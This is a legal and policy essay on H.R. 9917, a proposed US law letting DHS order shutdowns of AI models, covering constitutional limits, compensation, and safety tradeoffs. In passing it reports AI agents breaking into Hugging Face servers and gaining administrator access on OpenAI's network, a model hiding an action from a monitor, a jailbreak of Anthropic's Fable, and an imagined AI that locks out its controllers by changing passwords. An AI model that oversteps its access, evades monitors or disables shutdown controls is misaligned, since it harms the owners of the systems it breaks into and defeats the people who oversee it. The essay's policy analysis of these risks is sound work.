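In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, Thayer (2026) argues that chatbots deserve much weaker protection than social media because they are interactive services responding to individual users. The digital rights group EFF warns that if chatbot output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. EFF has the better argument, and it doesn't depend on whether a chatbot means what it writes. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that held back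 communist propaganda mailed from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans receiving the mail, regardless of what rights the foreign senders had.

Users' access is therefore the safest ground for a First Amendment claim. In the TikTok case, the Court accepted that an effective ban on a platform with 170 million American users burdens their expression in a "non-trivial way". It then assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. A court reviewing the shutdown of a popular model would probably do the same, then consider whether the government had a good enough reason.

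### A censored newspaper or a closed bookshop

The developer would call the shutdown a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it happens. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned an order that barred a newspaper from publishing over earlier issues that officials considered scandalous. A shutdown order likewise blocks every future answer, including those about tax returns and Shakespeare, because of something the model did.

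The government would rely on *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986). In 1982 an undercover deputy sheriff in New York State saw customers having sex and soliciting for prostitution inside an adult bookshop. State law required any building used that way to close for one year. The owners objected that they had a right to sell books there, and New York's highest court agreed, because an injunction against the sexual activity would have been enough. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, holding that the First Amendment did not protect the shop from a general public health law aimed at conduct with no element of expression.

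The Court said the closure was not a prior restraint because the owners could sell the same books elsewhere and because the closure did not depend on any judgement about what the books contained. The second reason applies well to an order against runaway agents, but the first applies less well because a developer told to stop all inference can't offer the same model elsewhere, although its users can switch to a competitor.

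*Arcara* differs from an AI shutdown in two other ways. First, the bookshop's customers did not need the books to break the law, but the same process that writes a user's poem also writes the commands an agent uses to break into a server. Second, New York's law applied to every kind of building, while H.R. 9917 applies only to large AI developers. That makes the bill look more like the tax on large purchases of newsprint and ink that the Court struck down in 1983 because it singled out newspapers. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting in *Arcara*, objected that a state should not be able to suppress speech without justification just because its law is general. A court that shared his concern would have good reason not to extend *Arcara* to AI.

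The TikTok ruling gives judges a middle course. The Court upheld the 2024 sale-or-ban law without dissent. It found the law content-neutral because the government aimed to keep China from collecting Americans' data, whatever videos they watched. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a law serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden "substantially more speech than necessary".

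An order to stop agents from hacking should pass that test, and the bill's proportionality rule helps because it requires DHS to match the response to the incident. A full shutdown would be much harder to defend if suspending three accounts would have stopped the attack. The justices also stressed that their TikTok ruling was narrow. Congress itself had named TikTok, after years of negotiation, and allowed 270 days before the ban took effect. Under H.R. 9917, a single official could choose the company and act the same night, even if no foreign adversary was involved. The D.C. Circuit, which would hear the company's challenge, upheld the TikTok law even while assuming that the stricter test for content-based laws applied. The government therefore has a reasonable chance even if judges apply the stricter test.

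### What a model says and what it does

In the TikTok case, the Court saw a sign that the law was content-neutral in the fact that TikTok could not avoid it by changing its speech. This is especially useful for sorting shutdown orders. If a developer could get its model back just by changing the model's answers, the order is probably about speech.

An order to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face would regulate conduct. An agent's commands are text, but they cause harm when a computer carries them out, whether or not anyone reads or believes them. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, which generally defends AI speech, accepts that using AI does not make an illegal act legal. According to Techdirt, the federal appeals court for the western states held in August 2026 that when an AI agent gets into a computer, the hacking law treats a person as having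 accessed it.

A model that explains how to make a pathogen is a harder case, because the danger lies in the content of its answers. The government would have to prove a compelling interest and show that it had restricted no more speech than necessary. It might succeed, since in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Court let Congress forbid even peaceful advice to designated terrorist groups. But DHS would have to explain why blocking those answers was not enough. The June order against Anthropic would have had this weakness. Commerce was concerned that Fable might help users hack, and it withdrew the order after the company trained a filter against the reported technique.

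If officials shut down a chatbot because its output criticised the President or took a position on vaccines, they would almost certainly lose in court. Cato Institute commentary on the June order argues that AI tools are themselves speech and that one official should not be able to silence a whole model. Courts have not gone as far as the first claim, but the second is a sound reason to put limits in the statute.

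Most of the bill's triggers concern conduct, which is its best protection against a First Amendment challenge. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* that most current AI proposals are unconstitutional because they restrict content, but his examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI.

Two clauses in the bill are less careful. The death-or-damage trigger covers "conduct" that causes deaths, which could include a chatbot persuading people to harm themselves. The other clause requires companies to be able to suspend any user whom DHS identifies as likely to break the law "or the terms of service", and an emergency order may call for such suspensions. A company's terms can prohibit lawful speech, such as erotic fiction or campaign leaflets, and a cabinet secretary generally may not enforce that kind of rule, even though a private company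 may. Congress should delete the reference to terms of service and forbid any order based on the viewpoint of a model's answers.

An official might also use a real incident as a pretext to punish a developer for its politics. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who joined the majority in *Arcara*, wrote separately that the result would change if a city used a nuisance law as a pretext for closing a shop over its books. The majority also left room for a claim of selective prosecution, but the shop's owners had offered no evidence of it. A developer would need such evidence, but H.R. 9917 does not require DHS to give written reasons that the developer could compare with the department's treatment of other companies.

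A company with a good speech claim may also need to sue quickly. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a judge ruled against Elon Musk's xAI in its challenge to a state ban on "nudify" apps, partly because the company had waited almost three months to sue. A developer that negotiates for months before suing could likewise lose its chance of an early injunction.

### How far CISA may redraw the law

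The Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law only if Congress gives it an "intelligible principle" to follow. The requirement is easy to meet. The *Harvard Law Review* comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

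*FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided in June 2025, concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect enough from phone companies to support the fund, but had set no rate. Challengers argued that this gave the commission Congress's power to tax. The Supreme Court rejected the argument six to three, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund* (2025). SCOTUSblog explains that Justice Elena Kagan read "sufficient" in the statute as setting both a minimum and a maximum, so the commission had to collect what the programmes needed and no more.

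The bill's emergency clause should easily survive a nondelegation challenge. DHS must first find one of four listed incidents, and the word "proportionate" limits its response much as "sufficient" limited the charge on phone companies.

CISA's power to redefine who is covered is more open-ended. Both definitions begin "except as otherwise provided", so a rule can replace the thresholds of $500 million in revenue and $100 million in computing. The draft tells CISA to consider three factors and any others "the Secretary determines relevant", but it sets no upper or lower limit. CISA could presumably cut the revenue threshold to $5 million, which would expose many small firms to emergency orders, or adjust it to leave out one favoured company. Still, a nondelegation challenge would probably fail, because the listed factors give more guidance than many laws the Court has upheld.

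The major questions doctrine is a greater risk for CISA. It requires Congress to clearly authorize an agency's claim to a power of vast economic or political significance. The law blog Notice & Comment suggests that the doctrine is one reason the Court seems to be losing interest in reviving nondelegation.

The latest example is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in February 2026. President Trump had used IEEPA to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country, relying on his power to "regulate" imports. Six justices held that the act does not authorise tariffs. Only three of them relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the first three, refused to exempt emergency laws from the doctrine and quoted Jackson's warning in *Youngstown* that emergency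 powers "tend to kindle emergencies". That part of the opinion did not have a majority, but earlier rulings had already established the doctrine.

H.R. 9917 expressly allows DHS to order a shutdown, so the doctrine should not threaten the emergency power. It is more of a threat to an export order like the one in June, which based a nationwide shutdown on laws that never mention AI models.

How far CISA can change the definitions depends on the word "update". In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules did not permit the cancellation of $430 billion of debt. Judges would probably let CISA lower the computing threshold as prices fall, or count a company's latest revenue instead of last year's, but probably would not let it add every hospital that runs a purchased chatbot. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing is a closer case.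 CISA must consider the need to cover companies whose work could advance dangerous capabilities, but dropping the revenue test looks more like writing a new definition than updating the old one.

Congress could avoid the argument by setting a range, for example by letting CISA halve or double each dollar threshold. If Congress wants to cover laboratories without revenue, it should name them in the statute.

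### Paying for a shutdown

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. If DHS seized a developer's weights to run the model itself, it would almost certainly have to pay. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court required payment when the government made farmers hand over part of their raisin crop. A shutdown order would let the company keep its weights but forbid their use, and courts are much less likely to require payment for restrictions on use.

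In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), landowners near Lake Tahoe could not build for 32 months while a regional agency prepared a development plan. The Court rejected their claim that a temporary ban on all use always requires compensation. Judges must weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, though the Court suggested that they should be sceptical of bans lasting more than a year.

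An older case more closely resembles an AI shutdown. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines for nearly three years to free workers and equipment for more useful mining. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court held that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not occupied or used the mines.

The developer's best reply is that a frontier model, unlike gold left underground, may be obsolete within a year. A six-month shutdown could therefore destroy most of its value. The Court has required compensation when a regulation removes all the economic value of land (*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council*, 1992), but in the same opinion it warned owners of other property to expect that new rules might make it worthless. Most developers would also keep their other models and could sell the next one.

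The government has a further defence when the property itself is dangerous. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court held that Virginia did not have to pay for ornamental cedar trees it had cut down because they carried a disease fatal to nearby apple orchards. In *Lucas*, the Court added that a legislature can't avoid payment just by declaring a use harmful. The restriction must reflect limits that property law already placed on the owner, such as the rule against nuisances. This reasoning fits agents that break into other people's computers well, but it doesn't fit a model that hid one harmless action from a monitor, even though DHS could call that a covered incident.

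Even a company that won compensation would usually wait years for it in the Court of Federal Claims, and winning would not restore its model any sooner. Customers are less likely to be compensated. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court denied compensation to a business that lost a valuable steel contract because the government had requisitioned the steelmaker's output.

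Congress could still compensate a company when a court finds that an order had no reasonable basis. This would give DHS a reason to check its evidence. The money should come from a general fund rather than CISA's budget, so that officials don't hesitate during a real attack.

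## Weighing whether central shutdown orders make people safer

A shutdown power could survive constitutional challenges and still make people less safe. It helps when a company would otherwise leave a dangerous system running, but does harm if officials use it on a system that posed little danger. Nobody knows how common either case would be. No US agency has used an emergency-stop power written for AI, so both sides rely mainly on the June order, the Hugging Face breach and experience with older technologies.

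### The case for a government power

When an AI agent breaks into another company's servers, the victim suffers most of the damage, but the developer loses revenue if it shuts the system down. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore act too late. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks accused Anthropic of this in June, saying that it had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Anthropic disputes his account. The Hugging Face breach is better evidence that developers can fail to stop in time, although revenue played little part in it. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after a security alert because they misjudged what they were seeing, and an official reading the same alert might have made the same mistake.

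The government may also know something the company doesn't, such as which customer is working for a foreign intelligence service. In June officials reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said the officials had not raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. If the suspicion was real, telling the company would have been a less disruptive first step than a worldwide ban. Forcing the company to act becomes useful when it doesn't believe the warning, or when officials can't reveal enough to convince it.

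Lieu's own argument is mostly about preparation. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes, and the improvised calls and deadlines of 12 June support his point. A statute could also replace arbitrary action with known rules, but only if officials have to use it, and H.R. 9917 would still let them use the export letter instead.

Some of the bill's supporters argue for an off switch without explaining why the government should decide when to use it. In statements published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Moran speaks of making sure that humans "keep the capability to control the technology we build", and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers who can shut down their agents will ship faster and win customers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI does endorse emergency authority for the government, and wants Congress to act before a crisis.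 Connor Leahy of ControlAI wants the government to be able to shut down AIs that threaten national security. He calls the bill a step in the right direction and says that more work is needed on the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI.

Lieu's comparison with product recalls supports his critics' case as much as his own. The Food and Drug Administration can order dangerous food off the shelves, but it must first give the company a chance to stop selling and recall the food voluntarily. If the agency then issues an order, the company can have a hearing within two days. H.R. 9917 provides for neither the chance to act voluntarily nor such a hearing.

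### What Dario Amodei asked for

On 10 June, two days before Commerce's letter, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for federal power over the release of frontier models, which he compared to aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed unacceptable risks. Amodei wanted the power confined to those four risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

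Anthropic (2026) gave more detail in a framework published with the essay. Under one option, an agency could act if a company had skipped the required reports, if its outside evaluator lacked independence, time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. In extreme cases the agency could make the company restrict a model already in service. The framework also lists possible limits on the agency, which might have to sue for any remedy, treat models of equivalent capability alike, and refrain from acting on its own assessment of risk. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could impose a temporary measure that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

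Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* points out that the June order partly resembles this proposal, since the order concerned hacking and relied on a finding by a third party, Amazon. But Anthropic's framework requires evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer, and Amazon is a major Anthropic investor.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* criticizes Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, comparing it to drug companies designing an approval process that keeps generic rivals off the market. The framework's thresholds weaken this criticism because they exempt any company that earns no more than $500 million a year from AI and spends no more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The tests could still be a heavier burden for a well-funded newcomer than for Anthropic, so Congress should not let the established companies write them.

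The proposal could delay a shutdown in an emergency because it doesn't let the agency rely on its own assessment. If an AI agent started attacking a bank, no evaluator would have written a report about the attack yet. The agency would have to wait for one unless the company had already broken another rule.

### Political punishment and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

An official who can shut down a company's main product can use that power to retaliate against the company. Critics' best evidence comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to loosen contract terms that barred domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. HSF Kramer (2026) describes the Pentagon's demand as central to the litigation.

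In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. The label stopped defence contractors from using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work. According to the R Street Institute, the Pentagon had never before given this label to an American company. Congress wrote the underlying procurement laws to keep adversaries from sabotaging government systems. Tech Policy Press reports that the administration also wanted to bar every federal agency and government contractor from doing business with Anthropic.

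Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked Trump's ban and one of the designations, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, giving more weight to the military's control over its purchasing during a war than to one company's financial losses. Forecast International noted in mid-June that the label was still in force, although some commentators had predicted in March that it would quickly fail in court.

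The export order came during this litigation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The R Street Institute concludes that any administration can now use the same tool against a company that becomes inconvenient.

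There is also evidence that officials were sincerely worried. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, quotes a Politico report in which a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The officials who called Amodei came from the Treasury, Commerce and the national cyber director's office, not the Pentagon. Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 as well. The grudge may have made officials less patient with Anthropic without being their reason for acting.

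H.R. 9917 would require DHS to identify an incident, which Commerce did not have to do, but its triggers are so broad that DHS could easily find one. Congress could narrow them and adopt Anthropic's equal-treatment rule, perhaps by requiring DHS to tell Congress which comparable models it left running and why. Companies may also struggle to get quick relief in court. In the Pentagon litigation, Anthropic won it from a trial judge but not from the D.C. Circuit, which would hear every company's challenge under H.R. 9917.

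Better drafting can't address a shutdown threat that officials never carry out. If a company gives in during a contract dispute because it fears a shutdown, a court has no order to review.

### Could attackers use the switch?

Another objection is that a mandatory off switch gives attackers something to steal. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* calls the bill's requirement a backdoor. The Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993, encrypted phone calls but kept a way for the government to listen. Researchers found a serious flaw in it the next year. The op-ed accepts that the comparison has limits, because an off switch endangers the availability of a service rather than the secrecy of calls.

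The comparison is also weak because the episode is poor evidence that strangers will take over a mandatory mechanism. The flaw that Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found in 1994 let users keep the encryption while forging the data the government needed to decrypt their calls. This shows that a mandatory mechanism can fail when officials need it.

Under H.R. 9917, DHS would send an order and the company's own engineers would carry it out, so the bill also wouldn't give DHS access to the company's controls. Anthropic's engineers took two models offline within about five hours in June, though no law required them to have a switch. Since large developers can already do most of what the bill requires, the requirement would create few new openings for attackers.

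Shutdown switches become easier to hijack as companies make them faster. A full shutdown that needs several people and an hour is hard to hijack but may come too late. If one automated command is enough, anyone who steals the right password can take the service down. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a group of servers on its research network. Agents with that much access might disable shutdown controls kept on the same machines, and a human attacker with the same access might use them. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imagined AI that has locked out its controllers by changing the passwords on its own servers, which would make any switch that depended on those passwords useless.

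The U.S. House draft requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability but not to secure it or practise using it. Congress could require separate networks and passwords for the controls, two people's approval for a full shutdown, and regular drills. It could also prohibit any direct government connection to the controls. These measures would address most of the objection, though a few trusted insiders could still stop the system.

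### Reasons to hide an incident

H.R. 9917 uses the same list of events for company reports and shutdown orders, so a company's report can give DHS the finding it needs to shut down the company's product. A company that doesn't report risks a fine of up to $2 million a day, but only if DHS finds out. The draft tells DHS to consider voluntary disclosure when it sets a fine for breaking the law, but that doesn't help a company that has broken no rule and fears a shutdown.

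Lieu notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside systems during testing. OpenAI did so a month after the June order showed what officials might do, so fear of a shutdown doesn't always keep companies from disclosing incidents. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack on its servers, and the companies knew that no official had clear authority to stop their models over a testing accident. Companies might disclose such incidents less often if a law created that authority.

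Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976 pilots and mechanics have sent confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalise someone for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days, although this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could similarly bar DHS from ordering a full shutdown over an incident that the company promptly reported and has contained, unless the danger returned.

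Companies also need a reason to look for incidents. Anthropic's framework would give a developer 15 days to report an incident, starting when it discovers the incident or facts that should lead it to suspect one, so ignoring those facts would not delay the deadline. The framework would also give employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and protect those who report in good faith to the government. H.R. 9917 has no whistleblower protection.

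Shutdown orders could also change which flaws outsiders report. Amazon gave the government one report about a jailbreak, and Fable was offline a day later. A researcher who only wants a flaw fixed may hesitate to report it if customers could lose the product, while a competitor may readily report a minor one. The R Street Institute asks whether the government has a kill switch "every time a vulnerability surfaces, regardless of who makes the claim". CAISI could reduce this problem by reproducing an outsider's finding before DHS acts on it, except when an attack is already under way.

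### When the shutdown does the damage

The CyberScoop op-ed also warns that the bill would build kill switches into banking, power grids and water systems as those industries come to rely on AI agents. The warning is partly misplaced, because a service that depends on one company's model can already fail when that company has an outage. According to Bracy, Brian Hengesbaugh, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, advised companies after the June order to include the loss of AI models in their continuity planning, which is good advice with or without a shutdown law.

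An ordered shutdown is still worse than most outages, since it may last for weeks and affects every customer, including those whose use is harmless. Whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on its length. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shutdown costs customers $50 million a day and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the danger is real. One day offline is worthwhile if the chance of real danger is above 5 percent. Eighteen days, the length of the June restriction on Fable, would cost $900 million, so the chance would have to be above 90 percent.

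Officials could therefore be right to stop a model on weak evidence but wrong to keep it off without stronger evidence. Short first orders and partial measures would reduce the harm from mistakes. But a full shutdown of a popular model will always harm some people who did nothing wrong, and that harm will grow as more hospitals and utilities depend on a few developers.

### False security

A shutdown stops only harm that depends on the model running. It can't take back exploit code that a user has already copied or repair the flaw that the code attacks. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from upgrading vulnerable computer systems, and that central control may concentrate power in a few companies and federal agencies. The Washington Examiner op-ed,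 by a group of lawyers and technologists, likewise favors testing, secure design and resilience.

These are good reasons to do more than pass a kill switch bill, but they don't give much reason to reject one. H.R. 9917 authorises no money, so it takes nothing directly from the budget for repairing hospital networks. The stronger worry is that legislators will think they have dealt with AI risk once they have voted for an off switch. Some will presumably be tempted to think so, given the 86 percent support in the poll Lieu cites. A shutdown law can't supply stockpiles, disease surveillance or stronger infrastructure. These take years to build and can't be created during a crisis, which is why Anthropic's framework pairs its rules for developers with spending on defences.

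### Customers who go elsewhere

If Washington makes American models less dependable, some customers will choose others. According to Bracy, the security experts who protested to the administration in June wrote that Chinese open-weight models "are only months behind the best American models".

This argument is strong when the danger is misuse. A criminal who loses access to Fable can download another model, and Anthropic found in tests that several other models could do everything described in Amazon's report. A shutdown helps against misuse only if the model gives criminals something they can't easily get elsewhere. The argument is much weaker when agents have escaped their operator's control. Agents that run on OpenAI's servers stop when OpenAI stops inference, regardless of which models Chinese companies have published. This difference is a reason to write the power mainly for runaway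 systems and to require proof of an unusual capability before officials use it against a jailbreak.

Asian technology executives used the disruption from the June order to promote their own products, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Nobody appears to have measured how many customers left. A DHS order also could not reach customers who switched to an open-weight model. Rare, predictable orders should drive away fewer customers than an unexplained ban, but any American shutdown power gives foreign competitors a selling point.

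### Trust abroad

European politicians reacted to the June order within days. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister and presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Fable had been on the market for only three days, so few hospitals can have depended on it, and the politicians were objecting mainly to the precedent.

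The order added to an existing push to strengthen Europe's own technology. Earlier in June, the European Commission had proposed a package covering chips, cloud services and AI. The Next Web's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (2026) reports that EU finance ministers pressed for guaranteed access to Anthropic's systems and that Austria suggested hosting the company. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the episode to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of a systemic "model risk".

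On 16 July Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats talking points against the idea of a kill switch in US technology. "There is no government 'magic button,'" the cable said, according to Reuters. It argued that "pausing narrow uses" of a product, or asking for 30 days of testing before release, is not a kill switch. It also told diplomats to oppose "digital sovereignty" measures, such as rules that limit American companies' market access or make them store data locally. Diplomats were to describe building rival AI systems from scratch as a waste of resources.

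Rubio was right that no official has a shutdown button, since Commerce needed Anthropic's engineers to take the models offline. But the June order was broad, covering every use by every foreign national. The timing of his message was also unlucky, because Lieu and Moran introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, the day after Reuters reported on the cable.

Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the June order proved that the United States had a real kill switch and was willing to use it. Another member, Aura Salla of Finland, linked her distrust to Trump's threats against Denmark. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations sympathised with the safety concerns behind the order, but told Reuters that tariffs and sanctions against friendly countries had made the American pitch hard to believe. If they are right, an AI statute can restore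 only a small part of the lost trust.

H.R. 9917 would improve matters for foreigners in one respect, because its triggers depend on what a system does rather than who uses it. Congress could go further by prohibiting orders that single out users by nationality unless the evidence concerns particular foreign users. It could also require prompt notice to allied governments whose hospitals or utilities would lose service. Those governments would still have no vote on a U.S. order, so some would keep paying for alternatives.

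### Alternatives to a central order

| Arrangement | Who decides to stop the system | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-run shutdown with outside audits | The company | Minutes | The auditor can't compel a stop |
| State law | A state official or court | Hours to months | States have little foreign intelligence, and their orders may conflict |
| Liability | The company, which expects to pay for harm | Minutes, if the threat works | Courts award damages years later, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company owns |
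| Court order | A judge, at an agency's request | Hours to days | The judge depends on the agency's evidence |

A company can stop its own system faster than any official can order it to. Outside auditors could make company-run shutdowns more trustworthy by checking that the shutdown switch works and that the company has written down when it will use it. Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models and publish a review. Because companies may look for a lenient evaluator, the framework suggests that agencies rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, randomly assign the best ones.

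Audits should include unreleased models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that such models can leak or be misused inside the company. She suggests assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was an internal one, which supports her argument.

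OpenAI's proposal relies on government testers but leaves the final decision with the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. This avoids political shutdowns, but a company could still release a dangerous model despite the government's objections.

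State laws have so far been more successful at disclosure than at control. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals have failed, while modest ones that resemble existing industry practice have become law. States can usefully require incident reports and protect whistleblowers, and H.R. 9917 would not stop them. Emergency orders from individual states are a worse idea, because a single state official might force a developer in California to stop its model for the whole country. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu makes a similar point about regulation in general, asking the industry whether it wants one federal regulator or 50 state regulators.

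Liability addresses the problem of who pays more directly than a shutdown order does. If OpenAI must compensate every company its agents break into, it has a reason to stop them before anyone tells it to. The technology trade group NetChoice objected to California's 2024 shutdown bill in *Flicking the Kill Switch on California’s AI Leadership*, arguing that the bill relied on hypothetical risks and would hold developers liable for criminals' misuse. The first objection is weaker since the Hugging Face breach. The second is still reasonable for misuse, but it doesn't apply to agents that break into a company without anyone asking them to.

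Liability can also discourage a company from shutting down a system. A developer that obeys a government order can tell its customers that it had no choice, but one that stops voluntarily may face claims for breach of contract. Congress could protect companies from those claims when they pause a system in good faith and report why. This would lower the cost of stopping early without giving any official power over the company.

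The closest substitute for the power in H.R. 9917 is to require a court order before every shutdown. This would give a company the best protection against a political vendetta, but the agents would keep running while DHS prepared its evidence and found a judge. At Hugging Face, the agents gained administrator access in under 13 hours. A bill that requires a judge's approval first should therefore also require a judge on duty at all hours, a standard application form and a ruling within an hour or two.
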